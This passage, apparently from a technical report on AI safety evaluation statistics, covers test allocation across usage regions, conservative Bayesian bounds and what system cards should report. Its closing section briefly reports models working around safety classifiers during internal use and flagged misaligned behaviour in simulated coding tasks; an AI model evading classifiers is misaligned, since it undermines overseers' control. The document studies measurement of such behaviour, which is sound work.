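The equal reserve barely raises the standard error when the evaluator's guesses are right, because small departures from the best allocation have little effect on it. If the evaluator has misjudged region C, the reserve gives that region 130 tests instead of 100.

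A reserve that follows real use makes the estimate worse in both cases. Region C accounts for 1.9% of use, so it gets about four of the 200 reserve tests, but it loses 20 from the main plan. This kind of reserve is useful if the evaluator also wants to report prevalence. If the guesses are right, it cuts the standard error of the prevalence estimate from 0.33 to 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.28 for an equal reserve. The evaluator should therefore choose the form of the reserve based on which mistake would do the most damage.

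### Allocations that limit the worst case

An evaluator who trusts none of the guesses can look for the allocation with the smallest worst-case loss, which statisticians call a minimax allocation. That allocation depends on how the evaluator measures loss.

One way to judge a plan for allocating tests is to divide its variance by the variance of the best plan for the true failure rates. Ho, Owen and Pan (2025) prove in *Quasi-Monte Carlo with one categorical variable* that equal allocation, or the nearest whole-number split, minimizes the largest possible value of this ratio. The ratio is largest when all the variation lies in the region with the fewest tests, and equal allocation makes that region's number of tests as large as possible.

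The worst case is that results vary in only one of the four regions. With 1,000 tests, the best plan would then put 997 in that region and one in each of the others. Equal allocation puts 250 there, so its standard error is never more than about twice the best possible. Proportional allocation gives region D a single test, so if D is the region that varies, the standard error could be 32 times the best possible. Reserving 200 tests and dividing them equally guarantees every region at least 50, which limits the factor to 4.5 however bad the guesses are.

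The evaluator may care more about the size of the error. *Screen Before You Add* (2026), a paper on combining several models, shows that the worst-case variance is smallest when the evaluator applies Neyman's rule to the largest variance each stratum could have. For pass-or-fail tests, the evaluator replaces each guessed failure rate with an upper limit, capped at 50% because results vary most at that rate.

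Suppose the evaluator is confident that the failure rates are below 0.5% in region A, 5% in B, 5% in C and 50% in D. With severity included, the rule assigns about 90 tests to A, 250 to B, 590 to C and 70 to D. The standard error of expected harm is 0.0115 at the true failure rates, and cannot exceed 0.022 as long as the limits hold. This is as precise as the plan with the equal reserve and correct guesses. An evaluator with no idea of the limits would use 50% for every region, and the rule would then assign tests in proportion to exposure times severity.

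A less pessimistic approach assumes that the evaluator knows only some moments of the distribution of failure rates, such as averages. *On the Semidefinite Representability of Continuous Quadratic Submodular Minimization* (2025) finds the best allocation in this case. In an example with 30 tests and three strata, the best division was 4, 13 and 13.

#### When the exposures are uncertain

The same idea works for exposures. Hait considered three plausible mixes of use over four regions. The plan chosen to minimize the widest interval across the three mixes had a worst-case interval 7% to 19% narrower than those of the plans made for each mix alone.

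In the running example, long unattended tasks (region D) might make up 0.1% of use or 1%. A plan made for 0.1% gives region D 83 tests, and if the true share is 1%, the standard error of expected harm is 0.035. A plan made for 1% gives region D 477 tests, which lowers that standard error to 0.020. If the true share is 0.1%, the standard error is 0.0145 under the plan made for 1% and 0.0114 under the plan made for 0.1%. Planning for the higher share seems worth it, provided the evaluator calculates the final estimate from the exposure shown in usage records.

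### Testing how much the answer depends on the assumptions

Suppose the evaluator misjudged region C, spread a reserve of 200 tests equally across the regions, and obtained these results. The last column is the 95% upper limit on each region's failure rate, multiplied by the region's exposure and severity.

| Region | Tests | Failures | Exposure | Severity | Estimated harm | Upper limit on harm |
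|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary questions | 170 | 0 | 90% | 1 | 0 | 0.016 |
| B: coding agents with write access | 523 | 10 | 8% | 10 | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| C: dangerous-science requests | 130 | 1 | 1.9% | 100 | 0.015 | 0.068 |
| D: long unattended tasks | 177 | 18 | 0.1% | 100 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| All use | 1,000 | 29 | 100% | | 0.040 | |

The upper limits show that Region C could change the conclusion. It alone could contribute up to 0.068, which is more than the estimate for all four regions together. Region D has by far the most failures, but after 177 tests we already know its contribution fairly precisely.

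An evaluator can use the rule of three to plan for this. For a clean record to show that a region contributes less than $h$ to expected harm, the region needs about

$$n_i = \frac{3\,e_i s_i}{h}$$

tests. With $h = 0.01$, this means 270 tests in region A, 240 in B, 570 in C and 30 in D, or 1,110 altogether. These limits hold at 95% confidence for each region separately. If the evaluator wants 95% confidence that all four hold at once, the 3 becomes 4.4 and the total rises to about 1,620.

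A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation with several priors. Suppose the developer will release the system only if expected harm is below 0.05. The observed rates give an expected harm of 0.040. If the evaluator uses the strong prior from the previous section for region C, which counts as 1,000 earlier tests with one failure, expected harm is 0.029. If the evaluator instead treats every failure rate in C as equally likely beforehand, expected harm is 0.054, and the developer would not release the system.

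The evaluator then knows where to spend more money. If 500 more tests in region C produced five failures, the same two priors would give 0.034 and 0.047, both below the threshold. An evaluator who can't afford more tests should report that the decision depends on the prior for region C.

Exposures and severities need the same treatment. If region D's exposure is out of date, as in the previous section, the estimate could be about a third of the true value. Neither prior for region C changes the estimate nearly that much, so better usage forecasts may be worth more than further tests.

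### Conservative Bayesian inference

Comparing a few priors leaves out many others. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only beliefs supported by evidence, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with them. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains this method. Researchers at City, University of London, including Bishop, Strigini and Zhao, developed it for safety-critical software.

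In the early 1990s, experts could not agree that the protection software for Sizewell B, a nuclear reactor in England, would fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Regulators eventually accepted the weaker claim of at most one failure in 1,000. Some of the reasoning seemed to be that anyone reasonably confident in the stronger claim could treat the weaker one as certain. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) worked out when that reasoning is justified.

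#### A worked bound

Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a system's failure rate is at most 0.05% and can say nothing more. Write $y$ for the 0.05% and $x$ for the remaining 1% of doubt. Before any tests, the least favourable prior puts 99% of the belief on a rate of exactly 0.05% and the other 1% on a rate of 100%. The chance that the next use fails is then

$$y(1-x) + x = 0.0105,$$

or about 1%. Almost all of it comes from the doubt. By the same formula, somebody who wants to turn a belief about one failure in 10,000 into a safe figure of one in 1,000 has to be 99.91% sure of that belief.

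Even one passing test rules out a rate of 100%. The least favourable prior after $n$ passing tests therefore puts the doubt on some lower rate $z$, chosen to maximise

$$y + (z-y)\,w, \qquad w = \frac{1}{1+\frac{1-x}{x}\left(\frac{1-y}{1-z}\right)^n}.$$

Here $w$ is the share of belief left on $z$ after the tests. If $z$ is very high, the passing tests have almost ruled it out. If $z$ is close to $y$, it hardly raises the average. After 50 passing tests the worst value is about 2%, and the bound on the chance of failure is 0.0573%. Once $n$ is above a few dozen, the bound is close to

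$$y + \frac{0.37}{n}\cdot\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

The table gives the exact figures that Bishop and colleagues calculated for two strengths of belief that the rate is at most 0.05%.

| Tests, all passed | Bound if 90% sure | Bound if 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 0.42% | 0.085% |
| 50 | 0.128% | 0.057% |
| 1,000 | 0.054% | 0.050% |

With a partly stated prior, the bound never falls below 0.05%, however many tests pass, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates. The assessor can get below 0.05% by also giving some probability to the system having no faults. If that probability is 50%, 50 passing tests lower the bound for the 99% belief to 0.032%. Such a probability may be reasonable for a simple program with a formal proof of correctness, but it is hard to defend for a language model that chooses its words partly at random.

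The method offers no protection if the stated belief is wrong. Suppose an evaluator is 99% sure that region C fails at most 0.05% of the time, when the true rate is 1%. All 100 tests would still pass with 37% probability, and the "conservative" bound would then be 0.054%, about 19 times too low. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% for the same tests without using any belief. An evaluator should therefore state only beliefs that somebody else could check.

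#### What it costs in tests

With a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely, 4,602 passing tests give 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. They also give a 99% chance that the next 46 uses will all succeed. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad calculated how many passing tests the second claim needs if the assessor specifies only part of the same prior. They kept the probabilities for three ranges of failure rate, divided at one in a million and one in 10,000, and left the rest of the prior unspecified. The second claim then needs 46,861 passing tests, about ten times as many.

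Much of that extra cost arises because the three ranges give so little information. The uniform prior puts 99.99% of the belief above one in 10,000, and the partial version doesn't specify where in that range the belief lies. As the ranges become narrower, the results approach those of the full prior.

If the assessor has stated only one belief, such as being 99% sure that the failure rate is at most 0.05%, a single failure during testing makes the worst-case chance of future failure 100%, no matter how many tests have passed. This happens because the least favourable prior puts the 99% on a rate of exactly zero. The failure rules that rate out, leaving only the other 1% of probability, which can be placed on a rate arbitrarily close to 100%. To avoid this, the assessor must also have evidence for a belief that the system is not perfect. With the three ranges above, one failure raises the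 required number of tests from 46,861 to 52,320, compared with a rise from 4,602 to 9,229 under the uniform prior.

These calculations assume independent tests. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that even small departures from independence can change the conservative results considerably, so an evaluator who tests many variants of each prompt would need even more tests.

An AI evaluator with 1,000 tests can't meet such requirements. The method is still useful for checking an argument that relies on a prior, because it shows how much of the conclusion comes from beliefs that nobody stated or defended.

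### What a reader needs to undo a wrong prior

A reader who disagrees with the evaluator's assumptions should be able to replace them and recalculate the result. To make that possible, the published report needs:

- the number of tests and failures in every region, including regions with no failures;
- the way the evaluator chose inputs within each region, with each input's chance of selection if the chances differed;
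- the exposure of each region, and where the figure came from;
- the severity scores, and the rule behind them;
- the guessed failure rates, and any prior that enters the estimate itself;
- the regions left out, with their exposures;
- the predictions that the developer fixed before release.

For instance, a reader who would score severity as 1 in region A and 5 elsewhere can use the results table above to calculate that expected harm is 0.009 on that scale. The overall total of 29 failures in 1,000 tests isn't enough for this calculation. The guessed failure rates don't affect it, but they explain why region C got so few tests.

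Existing reporting standards cover parts of this list. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for reports on tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developed in consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies and elsewhere. It covers the number of test items, the number of runs and the uncertainty. It also includes which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, what would prove the report's conclusions wrong, and whether the developer registered those conditions in advance. It has no item for exposure, which makes sense for tests of what a model can do, but an evaluator estimating expected harm has to add one.

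Some details, such as the exact requests in region C, would be dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and including a statement from that body in the report.

Selective publication can mislead readers even if every published number is correct. If a developer runs five evaluations and publishes only the best result, readers can't correct for the other four. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) therefore asks developers whether they ran unreported evaluations on earlier versions of the model, and how they handle unpublished results. It also suggests a way to fix predictions in advance without revealing them. The developer writes the predictions in a document, publishes a hash of it, and releases the document later. The hash is a short code calculated from the text, and it would change if anybody edited the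 text.

### What recent system cards provide

McCaslin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers' reports often leave out basic details of method. More recent system cards and related documents include some of the items on the list, especially predictions. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 forecasts misaligned behaviour in separate sections, one based on simulated ChatGPT use and the other on simulated use inside the company. Williams and colleagues propose that developers publish such forecasts in system cards, along with later checks against real use, so that readers can judge how far to trust the next forecast.

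Other results are harder to reuse. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that Astra behaved better on those tasks, but to estimate expected harm, a reader would also need the number of flags, their severity and the share of real use that such tasks represent.

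The summary of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes "rare" cases of the model working around safety classifiers during internal use, and "very rare" cases of another kind. "Rare" could mean one session in 100 or one in 100,000, and the difference would matter greatly in a region with a severity of 100.

Even exact counts can't always be converted into a rate. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a page describing one of Anthropic's main alignment tests, says the company runs 2,300 sessions on each model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. Another model plays the user and can rewind or restart a conversation. Because these sessions search for bad behaviour in unusual situations, they have no known exposure and belong with the red-teaming results.

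Readers also need figures for each region because an overall summary can hide a decline in one of them. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that the model had become worse at handling self-harm risks. Anthropic had reported the decline, but the reviewers said it did so quietly, under a reassuring headline. They found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.
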